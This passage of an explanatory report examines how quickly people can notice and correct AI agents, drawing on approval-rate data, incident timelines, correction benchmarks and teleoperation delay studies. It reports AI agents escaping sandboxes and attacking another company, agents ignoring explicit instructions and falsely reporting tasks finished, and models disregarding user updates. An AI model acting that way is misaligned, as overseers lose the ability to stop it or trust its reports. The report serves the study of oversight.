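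Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

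About 17% of the testers who met a dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who met one after 50 or more requests. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person fresh and tired. Fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, because about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. If everyone had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

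The setting may have lowered these numbers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make auto mode the default on several plans. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through.

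Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. A plan gives users more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't only reflect how closely they are paying attention. Still, the rejections show that people haven't stopped saying no to the agent altogether.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The 20% and 40% auto-approval rates from the February analysis are therefore out of date, and more users now have to notice problems while the agent is already working.

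### OpenAI's stop on 20 September 2026

In a company, one system may raise the alarm, one employee may see it and another may have to decide what to do. Any of these steps can delay stopping an agent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

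*OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 July, 23 days later, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking the AI company Hugging Face and moved to shut it down. Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack. A faster alert or a better stop button would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff had decided not to stop the evaluation.

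On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment meant to keep it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from the company's incident report, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (Thubron, 2026) describes the same sequence of events.

| Event | Approximate time since the agent's first successful query |
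|---|---|
| The monitoring system raises an alert | 12 minutes |
| A staff member acknowledges it | 15 minutes |
| Staff stop the run by hand | 2 hours 42 minutes |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Of the roughly 162 minutes, 147 came after a person had acknowledged the alert. In the control latency formula, noticing would account for at most 15 minutes, or about 9%, whereas it made up most of the delay in the invented email example. An instant alert would have saved 12 minutes.

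The published times don't show how much of the 147 minutes went to deciding to stop the run and how much went to getting it to stop. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the employee understood how serious the alert was. If staff assumed that the automatic stop had worked, they also had to notice that it had failed before they could act.

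## What does an agent do with a correction once it arrives?

Once a steering message leaves the queue, it is just more text in the model's context window, and the runtime doesn't check that the model acts on it. Suppose an agent has already archived 40 invoices when "Leave the invoices alone" arrives. The model has to treat the message as a change to its task, stop archiving, and work out whether the first 40 should go back to the inbox. It may reply "Understood" and still keep archiving or make the wrong choice about the first 40. A stop command avoids this problem because it bypasses the model.

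### Changing a web agent's task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on test versions of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. Partway through each task, a simulated user changes the request by supplying a missing detail (an addition), correcting a wrong one (a revision) or withdrawing a condition (a retraction). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the changes, and the researchers checked that an agent would need each one to get the right answer.

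To time the message, they first let the agent finish the original request and counted its actions. They then replayed those actions, inserted the message 60% of the way through by default, and let the agent carry on. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth. They measured success with a curve:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent took after the message before it succeeded at task i. The bracket is 1 if τ_i is at most k and 0 otherwise, so SR(10) is the share of tasks the agent completed within ten actions of the message. For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 40% and 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 33% and 38%. The curves rose quickly up to about ten actions and then flattened, so an agent that had not succeeded by then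 usually never did.

Ten actions take more than two minutes at 13 seconds each, the pace of the web agent that 20 people supervised in the study described earlier. But SR(k) measures the time to finish the whole task, and the agent may take its first corrected action much sooner.

For comparison, the researchers also ran each agent without the message and graded it on the changed request. The table shows only additions, and its success rates are calculated from the paper's task counts.

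| Model | Success with the message | Success without it | Extra tokens with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 13% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 8% | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 12% | 186 |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 8% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 8% | 89 |

The runs without the message show how often an agent would have got the right answer anyway. Opus succeeded at 54% of revision tasks with the message and 2% without it. For retractions, the figures were 52% and 30%. The success rate without the message was probably higher for retractions because an agent that meets an unnecessary condition can still end up with the right answer. Neither kind of run shows how the agents would have done with the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard for them, so we can't attribute every failure to the interruption.

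Haiku took about as many actions with an addition as without one, but wrote 1,699 more tokens. At 103 tokens per second, the speed given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, that takes about 16 seconds. Haiku's overhead was largest, at 2,624 tokens, on tasks it failed both with and without the message. On the four tasks that Sonnet completed without the message but failed with it, it took about 22 more actions with the message. So an overseer who sees a burst of activity after her correction can't assume that the agent is adapting to it. With revisions and retractions, most models wrote less when they got the message, perhaps because they no longer had to pursue a request that was wrong or needlessly strict.

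In an appendix, Zou and colleagues moved the message to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through. They conclude that large models do better with late messages and smaller ones do worse. Opus rose from 47% at the earliest point to 57% at the latest. However, Haiku's results at the last three points are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's at the last point are identical to Qwen's. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves little support for the claim about smaller models. DeepSeek's decline from 30% to 24% amounts to ten tasks.

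The researchers also sent up to three messages in one run. Opus succeeded at 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three, an expected gain because each message supplied information it needed. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. That drop amounts to a single task, though the paper treats it as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

### Results for newer models

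All six models are now old. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In this test, a change arrives when the agent reaches a set stage, such as seeing the first flight results, instead of 60% of the way through, which can be a different stage of the task for each agent. Some changes are conditional, such as accepting an overnight flight only if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

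The five models in the study met every requirement in 28% to 43% of the 181 tasks, but right after a change they adjusted appropriately about two-thirds of the time. An agent can thus start to comply and still miss part of the request by the end. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest success rate and took the fewest steps. The grading counts a change as unmet if the agent finishes before receiving it, which may have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate the most. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also helped build the tasks and judged the results, had the highest success rate.

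Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of the interruption itself in *SWE-Shift*. They saved each coding agent's work partway through a task and continued it twice from that point, once as planned and once after a change. Some changes were new requirements, corrective feedback or revised goals, and others altered the code or the tools. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% without a change to 25% with one, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 62% to 18%.

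Some of the drop comes from the changed task itself, which can involve more work and has to pass additional checks, rather than from a failure to adapt. Still, the drop is large for models that could usually finish the original task from the same point.

Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra scored 20 percentage points lower for late changes than for early ones, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower. The score mainly counts cases where both continuations succeeded. Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern in InterruptBench. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues designed their messages to add information without invalidating earlier progress, whereas a change in SWE-Shift can make finished work wrong, so an agent that has done more has more to repair.

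### Outdated assumptions and finished work

One InterruptBench task shows how an agent can receive a correction and still give an outdated answer. The agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user told it to start from Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the map's "From" field and the calculated route still used the old starting point, so the agent reported the wrong times. In the successful run, the agent changed the field, recalculated the routes and reported the new times.

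After a steering message arrives, the model's context still holds the original request and everything the model wrote while following it. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites studies in which models imitated their own earlier responses, kept to earlier reasoning after a correction, or let older information interfere with updated values. It also describes an experiment in which agents inherited notes that contained an outdated constraint. The agents rarely consulted the source record when they could spend only two of their six actions on checking, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could spend four. This suggests that agents hold on to outdated information more when checking it uses up actions they need for the task.

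In SWE-Shift, one type of change made an agent's evidence outdated, for example a test result that described an earlier state of the code. The agent had to gather fresh evidence before editing or declaring the task finished. None of the 17 systems, including the strongest models, ever succeeded both with and without this type of change, though this may partly reflect how strict the test was.

Correcting finished work poses a separate problem. *GitHarness* (2026) points out that when a user changes one detail, reusing everything leaves outdated content in place, while starting again may alter parts that were already right. In an example from SWE-Shift involving Django, a toolkit for building websites, a collaborator added a new function to the code while the agent was working. The agent used the function at first but later removed it. All 39 original tests still passed, so an overseer who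 relied on them would have missed the removal.

One remedy is to keep the current request separate from the conversation. *CohortFlow* (2026), a system that selects groups of patients for clinical research, stores the request as a structured list of requirements. Each correction changes only the requirements it concerns, and the system finishes updating the list before interpreting the next correction. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this approach in DynaRev, where rewriting the instruction while keeping the browser as it was improved both quality and efficiency, whereas resetting the browser made results worse.

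### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for several minutes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models 10% to 90% of the way through their working on maths and programming problems. They tested time-constrained interruptions, where they told the model to answer immediately or to hurry up, and update-driven interruptions, where they changed the problem.

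Updates caused the largest losses, and late ones reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The researchers attribute about 80% of these errors to "self-doubt", in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with the original problem. In one example, a jury can award a band between 0 and y points, and the update changes the minimum to 1. The model acknowledged the correction, then returned to the original wording and switched back and forth between the two.

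Time pressure caused two other kinds of failure. In "reasoning leakage", a model that had to answer at once kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In "panic", a model that was only asked to hurry stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%. An overseer who tells an agent to hurry may therefore get a worse answer, and may not save much time by telling it to answer now.

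The researchers added a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on harder maths and on programming. The same wording could be risky in an agent. Emails and web pages can contain instructions from strangers, and the added sentences could make the model more likely to follow them. The runtime would have to add the sentences only to messages that came from the overseer.

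These results carry over only partly to agents. The study used mainly open-weight models because the companies behind closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. The models also had no tools. Most of the agent products described earlier deliver a message between model calls, so the model reads it at the start of a new call rather than partway through its reasoning.

### When the user's change is wrong

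An agent that follows every correction will also follow mistaken ones. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents cope when a user makes a bad change to the code they are working on. Another agent wrote plausible edits, averaging seven lines, that conflicted with the task. When the tested agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user applied the edit and sent a message about it, up to three times per task.

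Across nine models and 200 tasks, the edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, while the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder, lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the failures examined, the user's conflicting code was still in place at the end. Opus 4.8 left it there in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with something that was also wrong.

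The losses occurred when the code conflicted with the task, and two further tests showed that interruption alone didn't cause them. Messages without any code change had little consistent effect in the four models tested, and helpful edits changed the average success rate by only 0.1 points across seven models.

SWE-Touch rewards an agent for overriding the user, while InterruptBench rewards it for following the user's new request. An agent that ignored all corrections could do well on SWE-Touch but would fail most of InterruptBench. A good SWE-Touch score therefore shows that an agent can keep to the original goal when the user's edit would defeat it, not that the agent is easy to steer. Keeping to the original goal is useful only if the user hasn't changed her mind about it.

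### Corrections in real coding sessions

Developers correct coding agents often, but usually after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A correction sent after the turn doesn't have to wait in a queue, but the agent has already made its changes by then.

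Some agents don't follow a correction even when the user repeats it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which users objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after users had repeatedly told them not to.

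Agents also misreported their own work in 23% of episodes, usually by saying too early that something was finished. In more than a quarter of these cases they had broken an instruction as well, for instance by falsely reporting that they had met a condition. An agent's statement that it has applied a correction is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The logs show a resolution in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. Some of the other episodes may also have been fixed, since users are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. The study also couldn't detect mistakes that nobody complained about, so it doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves before a user notices.

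Corrections may become less frequent as agents improve. *SWE-Together* (2026) found that more capable coding agents needed fewer corrections from a simulated user, though this user could not interrupt the agents during a turn.

A study at Meta gives a more favourable picture of how agents respond. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model periodically checks a coding agent's work. If it finds the agent ignoring instructions, repeating itself or misusing a tool, the system inserts advice into the running conversation. In real use, agents recovered in about 91% of the 5,194 sessions with one intervention and in about 80% of sessions that needed several.

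The 91% recovery rate probably overstates how well agents respond to correction. If the first piece of advice failed, the agent could receive a second, which would move the session out of the single-intervention group. An agent also counted as "recovered" if it stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it finished the task. The advice usually told the agent to return to its original task or to stop repeating itself, which is easier than adopting a new goal and undoing earlier work.

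### The agent's own lag

An agent that works from screenshots has its own delay, and the screen can change while it decides where to click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In a colour-matching game, one agent decided to click a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it needed to produce the click, which would have landed on an orange one.

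Su and colleagues call an action stale if it was valid on the screenshot but is no longer valid on the screen when the agent carries it out. Their system, NightWatch, adds a small, fast model that watches the screen while the main model works. The small model doesn't choose actions. It estimates the answers to fixed questions, such as whether a dialog box has appeared, and simple rules turn those estimates into one of three interventions:

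- **Interrupt:** if a dialog, an error or a different page appears while the main model is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and restarts the step with a new screenshot.
- **Void:** just before an action, NightWatch checks that its target is still there and that nothing covers it. If the check fails, it discards the action and has the agent decide again.
- **Wake:** after an action, NightWatch replaces the usual fixed pause. It waits for the screen to stop changing, judges whether the page has really finished loading, and then lets the agent look.

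In the colour game, NightWatch voided the click, and the agent chose correctly on its next attempt. On 100 OSWorld tasks with the larger of the two agents tested, the share of stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. Time spent outside the main model's reasoning fell by 33%, but total time fell by only 8% because reasoning took up most of the total. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

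The researchers also tested NightWatch on 49 web tasks in which the page changes while the agent works. With NightWatch, the larger agent's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, while the smaller agent's stayed at 34.7%. The gain is only about two tasks, which is weak evidence that NightWatch helps agents succeed more often. There is stronger evidence that it prevents misdirected clicks. When the researchers removed the void step, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

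NightWatch responds to the screen, and the study did not test messages from an overseer, but her corrections face the same gap. If she writes "not that one" while the model is producing a click, the click already reflects the old instruction. She can also cause a stale action by moving a folder that the agent is about to click. A runtime could treat her message like a new dialog box and cancel the reasoning or void the pending click, if the message arrives before the click does. Cancelling doesn't make the model faster, and the study found that when a screen changes faster than the agent can produce an action, every action is out of date before the agent can carry it out.

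## How does delay change the way people control remote machines?

People who control a remote machine through a delay tend to stop steering it continuously. They move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. This habit, known as move-and-wait, keeps them accurate but slows them down. It also depends on the machine staying still while they wait, which many AI agents don't do.

### Ferrell's model

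Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at MIT, began measuring the effect of delay in the early 1960s. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they timed people on a simple handling task and could sometimes predict how long it would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Ferrell then wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964). His operators used a basic manipulator that moved in two directions and gripped objects. Most came to make each movement without feedback, then hold still until they saw its result.

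Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the equation for how long a task then takes. With the parts that make up the undelayed task grouped together, it is:

T = T_0 + N × (t_r + t_d) + t_d

T_0 is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of corrective moves, t_r is the operator's reaction time, and t_d is the delay. Each corrective move adds one delay and one reaction time, because the operator has to see the result of the previous move before responding. The t_d at the end presumably covers the final action, such as closing the gripper, whose result also arrives late.

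Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs five waits. With a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, each wait lasts 3.7 seconds. The five waits add 18.5 seconds and the final delay adds 3.5, so the task takes 32 seconds. Halving the delay would save 10.5 seconds. Cutting the waits from five to two would save slightly more, 11.1 seconds.

Operators wait more times when a movement has to be more precise. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the room for error at the end, so each halving of the room for error adds about the same number of waits.

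### Three students and a 3.5-second delay

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether Ferrell's results held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction, much like a human one. NASA funded the work because a signal to the moon and back through a relay satellite took five to six seconds. Black created a 3.5-second delay by recording the camera picture on one video recorder and running the tape to a second, which played it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg. Each task had an easier and a more precise version, and there were 360 trials.

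Nobody told the students how to deal with the delay, and all three chose move-and-wait. The tasks took roughly ten times as long as they did without the delay. By Ferrell's model, a 5-second task would need about 11 waits to take that long. Black also found that completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and that each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself.

The delay added the most time where the task needed precision. The students carried objects across the table in large, careless moves, then lined them up in many small ones. Without the delay, a plate with a 0.625-inch hole was hardly any harder to fit over the half-inch peg than one with a 1-inch hole, but with the delay it took significantly longer.

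The delay also made depth harder to judge. The television picture was flat, so without the delay the students moved an object back and forth around its target until it looked right. They couldn't do this when they had to wait 3.5 seconds for each look. Sometimes they pressed the jaws against the table, which jammed the arm, and wasted several moves and waits before they realised. Holding still was also difficult, because breathing could shift a student's hand enough to spoil an alignment. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm's position during each wait.

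Later work supports the straight-line relationship between delay and time. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) cites an experiment in which Scholcover and Gillan found this relationship for a complex tracking task with a simple robot.

However, a longer delay can also increase the number of corrections. In the surgical training task in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators took 202 seconds to move a set of pegs at a delay of 600 milliseconds. At 900 milliseconds they took about 280 seconds, as calculated from the improvement reported for a predictive aid. If operators waited equally often at both delays, they would need about 260 waits for the extra 0.3 seconds per wait to explain the 78-second difference. But each wait at the shorter delay takes about 0.8 seconds including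 the reaction, so 260 waits would take more than 202 seconds. The operators probably made more corrections or more mistakes at the longer delay.

### Delay in surgery and driving

Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, studied delay with remote surgery in mind, though they used a general-purpose robot arm. Twelve men guided its tip through a course of eight small gates. The researchers added delays of 0 to 2.5 seconds to a video link that already lagged by a quarter to half a second.

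Without time pressure, the men generally took longer as the delay grew, but their error showed no clear trend. At delays beyond 1.5 seconds, they moved and paused. The researchers then paced them with beeps and gave them 90 seconds to finish, which left little time for pausing. Their error now rose with the delay, and some didn't finish. Delay can make operators slower or less accurate, and operators in a hurry have less choice between the two. The rise in error is only suggestive, though, because the differences between delays were not statistically significant across all 12 men.

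Experience made a clear difference. As the delay grew, experienced men's error rose by up to about 15% over their error with no added delay. Novices' error was about 10% to 35% above that same baseline.

Korte and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1.5 to 2 seconds, but other researchers report much lower ones. According to *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, operators noticed that their right hand was harder to use when delays exceeded 150 milliseconds, and many turned to move-and-wait at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Farajiparvar and colleagues cite a study of remote-controlled heart stent placement in which delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds made no significant difference, but delays above 400 milliseconds affected performance. These thresholds come from different tasks and mark different effects of delay. An operator can notice a delay before it affects the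 result, and can change strategy to keep the result from getting worse.

Short delays also affect driving. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot remotely. As the delay grew, they slowed down but still strayed further from the path. Both changes first became significant at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

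A robotic arm that copies its operator's hand stops when the hand stops, but a vehicle can keep rolling until a command to brake arrives. During a 300-millisecond delay, a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second travels 60 centimetres, while one moving at half that speed travels 30. Drivers who slow down therefore reduce how far the vehicle travels before their next correction takes effect. In the control latency formula, they lower r, the rate of action, because they can't shorten the delay.

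### A late start and a slow robot

*Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020) separates two kinds of delay. A robot may start late and then move at full speed, or it may start immediately and move slowly. Either way, it can reach the end of a movement 500 milliseconds behind the operator's hand.

Twenty-one people controlled a robot arm that copied their own arm movements. They put two foam blocks in a toy bin, stirred inside a cake pan and traced three handwritten letters. At best, the robot started moving about 90 milliseconds after the hand. The researchers raised this delay to 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds, or slowed the robot by roughly equivalent amounts.

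When the robot started moving 500 or 750 milliseconds late, nobody put both blocks away within the one-minute limit. This didn't happen with the slow robots. Tracing became less accurate with longer delays but tended to become slightly more accurate with slower robots. People also rated a late robot as less trustworthy and less predictable, but generally rated even the slowest robot at least as well as the normal one.

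The recorded movements help explain the difference. With a slow robot, people made larger movements than they needed, which kept it heading the right way at its top speed. With a delayed robot, they began starting and stopping, and at 750 milliseconds they overshot the top of a letter significantly more than with the normal robot. Operators can see at once that a slow robot has received a command and which way it is going, but with a delayed robot they can't tell whether the last command was right until the delay has passed.

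Move-and-wait can work with a late start if operators have enough time. Rakita and colleagues conclude that no strategy sufficiently overcame a long late start, but Black's students completed their tasks with a delay almost five times as long. The students had practised for four and a half hours and could work without the one-minute limit set for Rakita's participants, who had practised on one to three simple pick-ups.

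People may adapt poorly to late starts for a more basic reason. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites research by Held and Durlach suggesting that hand-eye coordination essentially can't adjust to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. With such delays, operators stopped connecting the machine's movements with their own.

### Constant and varying delay

According to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), congestion, limited bandwidth and lost data make the delay on real connections vary from signal to signal. One remedy is to estimate the longest likely delay and hold each signal until its total delay reaches that length, which makes the delay constant but longer on average.

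In *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*, Seo, Gupta and Ham tested whether people do better with a constant delay than with a varying one. In virtual reality, 36 people had ten minutes to load two rocks into a truck with an excavator on the moon. They worked first without delay, then with a constant delay of 3 seconds and with one that changed at random every second between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, in either order.

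| Delay | Loaded both rocks in time | Average time for the first rock | Average time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96 s | 225 s |
| Constant, 3 s | 54% | 395 s | 560 s |
| Varying, 2.5 to 3.5 s | 47% | 420 s | 570 s |

Constant and varying delay both made the work far slower, but the differences between them were not significant. The averages for both rocks understate the slowdown, because anyone who ran out of time counted as taking 600 seconds. This cap also makes any difference between the two delays harder to detect. The varying delay stayed within half a second of 3 seconds, so operators could treat it as nearly constant.

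Larger changes in delay may be harder to handle. Korte and colleagues first presented the delays in rising order, so the men could adjust gradually. When the same men later faced the delays in random order, their average error was consistently higher, even though they were more practiced by then.

### When the operator is the limit

Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, argue that networks no longer limit most remote control. They put the acceptable delay at under 300 milliseconds for remote surgery and under 500 for care robots, while a good 5G mobile connection takes 10 to 50. They see a harder problem in whether operators can take in what is happening, understand it, predict what comes next and choose what to do. Extra cameras can make this harder if operators have to combine the pictures in their heads.

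Varga and Haidegger had five people guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it, using a surgical research robot with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds. Results still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback, which lets the operator feel contact, generally helped experienced operators but gave novices one more thing to interpret. The case study shows that fast communication doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show how much each human factor matters, because workload wasn't measured.

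In a field test described in *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, operators used a surgical robot over four types of commercial connection. The number of errors did not differ significantly between connection types. In one of the two tasks, average time fell from 52.6 to 45.4 seconds as the test went on, which suggests that practice mattered more than the connection.

The network is only one source of delay. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) warns that using software to smooth a robot's movements can make them lag by over 200 milliseconds, even if each calculation takes less than one millisecond. The team recommends measuring the whole loop, from the person's movement to what the person sees, and aiming for less than about 100 milliseconds. They found that reducing the delay further brings less and less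 benefit.

Delay can make operators take detours, as they overshoot, wait and move back. AI systems that learn to control robots by imitating recorded human demonstrations can repeat the detours in those recordings. In one study, such systems kept about 90% of the extra distance, though that figure isn't specific to detours caused by delay.

### What carries over to AI agents

Nobody in these experiments was overseeing an AI agent, so the results apply to agents only by analogy. The biggest difference is that an agent may keep acting while its operator waits. In the worked example, the operator's five waits and the final delay added 22 seconds, during which the arm did nothing. An agent that changes two emails a second would change 44 in that time, so waiting to see whether a correction has worked is safe only if the agent also waits.

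Some agents build waiting into the work by asking for approval before every action, although Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Coding agents also stop at the end of each turn, and developers make most of their corrections then. This resembles move-and-wait, except that each "move" may contain dozens of actions. Black's students made large moves only where precision didn't matter. An overseer could likewise give an agent short tasks where a mistake would be hard to undo, and longer ones elsewhere.

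The difference between a robot that starts late and one that moves slowly probably matters for agents as well. A steering message waiting in a queue causes a late start, since the agent carries on as before and the overseer can't tell whether it will follow the correction. OpenClaw's early typing indicator makes the late start harder to recognise, because the indicator looks like the first movement of a slow robot.

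Ferrell's model doesn't apply directly to steering AI agents, because it treats the delay as known and the result of each move as fairly predictable. The delay of a steering message can vary by minutes, compared with half a second either way in the lunar simulation. The agent may also misunderstand the message, and then the overseer has to notice and write another. A clear first correction could save more time than a faster connection, just as cutting the waits from five to two saved more time than halving the delay.

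The thresholds in milliseconds carry over least, because they come from tasks in which a person's eyes continuously guide the hand. Someone reading an agent's log would hardly notice an extra 300 milliseconds. In that time, an agent deleting emails one at a time, at two a second, would delete at most one more, but the script in the Claude Code case, at 468 files a second, would delete about 140.

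## Why can a delayed correction make things worse?

When there is a delay between a person and the machine she controls, she may be correcting a situation that has already changed. If she corrects again before seeing the effect of her first correction, she can push the machine past its target and then too far back the other way. Operators of robot arms avoid this by making a move and waiting to see its effect, but a pilot about to land can't stop the aircraft to wait. Aviation engineers have therefore worked out in detail when corrections start to make an error worse.

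### Correcting an error that has already gone

Suppose an operator is trying to keep a remote vehicle on a painted line, and it starts 10 centimetres to the right. Once a second, she looks at the camera picture and moves the vehicle sideways to cancel the whole error she sees. In the table, positive numbers are centimetres to the right of the line and negative numbers are centimetres to the left.

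| Time | No delay | Picture 1 s old | Picture 2 s old | Picture 1 s old, half-size corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 s | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 s | 0 | −10 | −20 | −2.5 |
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | −20 | −2.5 |
| 5 s | 0 | 10 | −10 | −1.25 |
| 6 s | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 s | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 8 s | 0 | −10 | 40 | 0.6 |

If the picture is one second old, her first correction puts the vehicle on the line. The next picture still shows it 10 centimetres to the right, so she moves it another 10 centimetres and it ends up on the left. It then swings from side to side indefinitely. If the picture is two seconds old, the swings grow, and after eight seconds the vehicle is four times as far from the line as when she started, which is worse than if she had left it alone.

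Her corrections are too large for the delay, even though she reads the picture and moves the vehicle without mistakes. When she corrects only half the error she sees, the vehicle takes longer to reach the line but settles close to it.

### The crossover model

A pilot corrects continuously instead of once a second. For many steering tasks, the continuous version of the operator's rule is:

de/dt = −ω_c × e(t − τ)

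Here e is the error, τ is the total delay and ω_c sets how strongly the pilot and aircraft together respond to the error. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, write the same relationship in terms of frequency and call it the crossover model:

Y_p × Y_c = ω_c × e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p is the pilot's response and Y_c is the aircraft's. The frequency ω is in radians per second, with about 6.28 radians to a full cycle, and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. The pilot can remove most of an error that varies much more slowly than the crossover frequency, ω_c, but has almost no effect on one that varies much faster.

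The model treats pilot and aircraft as one unit because pilots adapt to what they fly. If a steady push on the stick makes the aircraft rotate at a steady rate, the pilot only has to respond in proportion to the error. If a steady push makes it rotate faster and faster, as in a spacecraft with its damping switched off, the pilot has to anticipate. Pilot and aircraft together behave much the same in both cases, but anticipating takes time. In an example from McRuer and Krendel, one pilot's effective delay was 0.14 seconds in the first task and 0.43 seconds in the second.

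Whether corrections shrink an oscillation or sustain it depends on when they arrive in its cycle. Even without a delay, the aircraft's position lags a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, behind the error that the pilot is responding to, because each correction takes time to build up. The delay adds more lag. When the total reaches 180°, half a cycle, a correction meant to reduce the error arrives in time to increase it. The phase margin is the amount of lag still available before that happens at the crossover frequency:

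Phase margin = 90° − ω_c × τ, with ω_c × τ converted from radians to degrees

| Crossover frequency | Total delay | Lag from the delay | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
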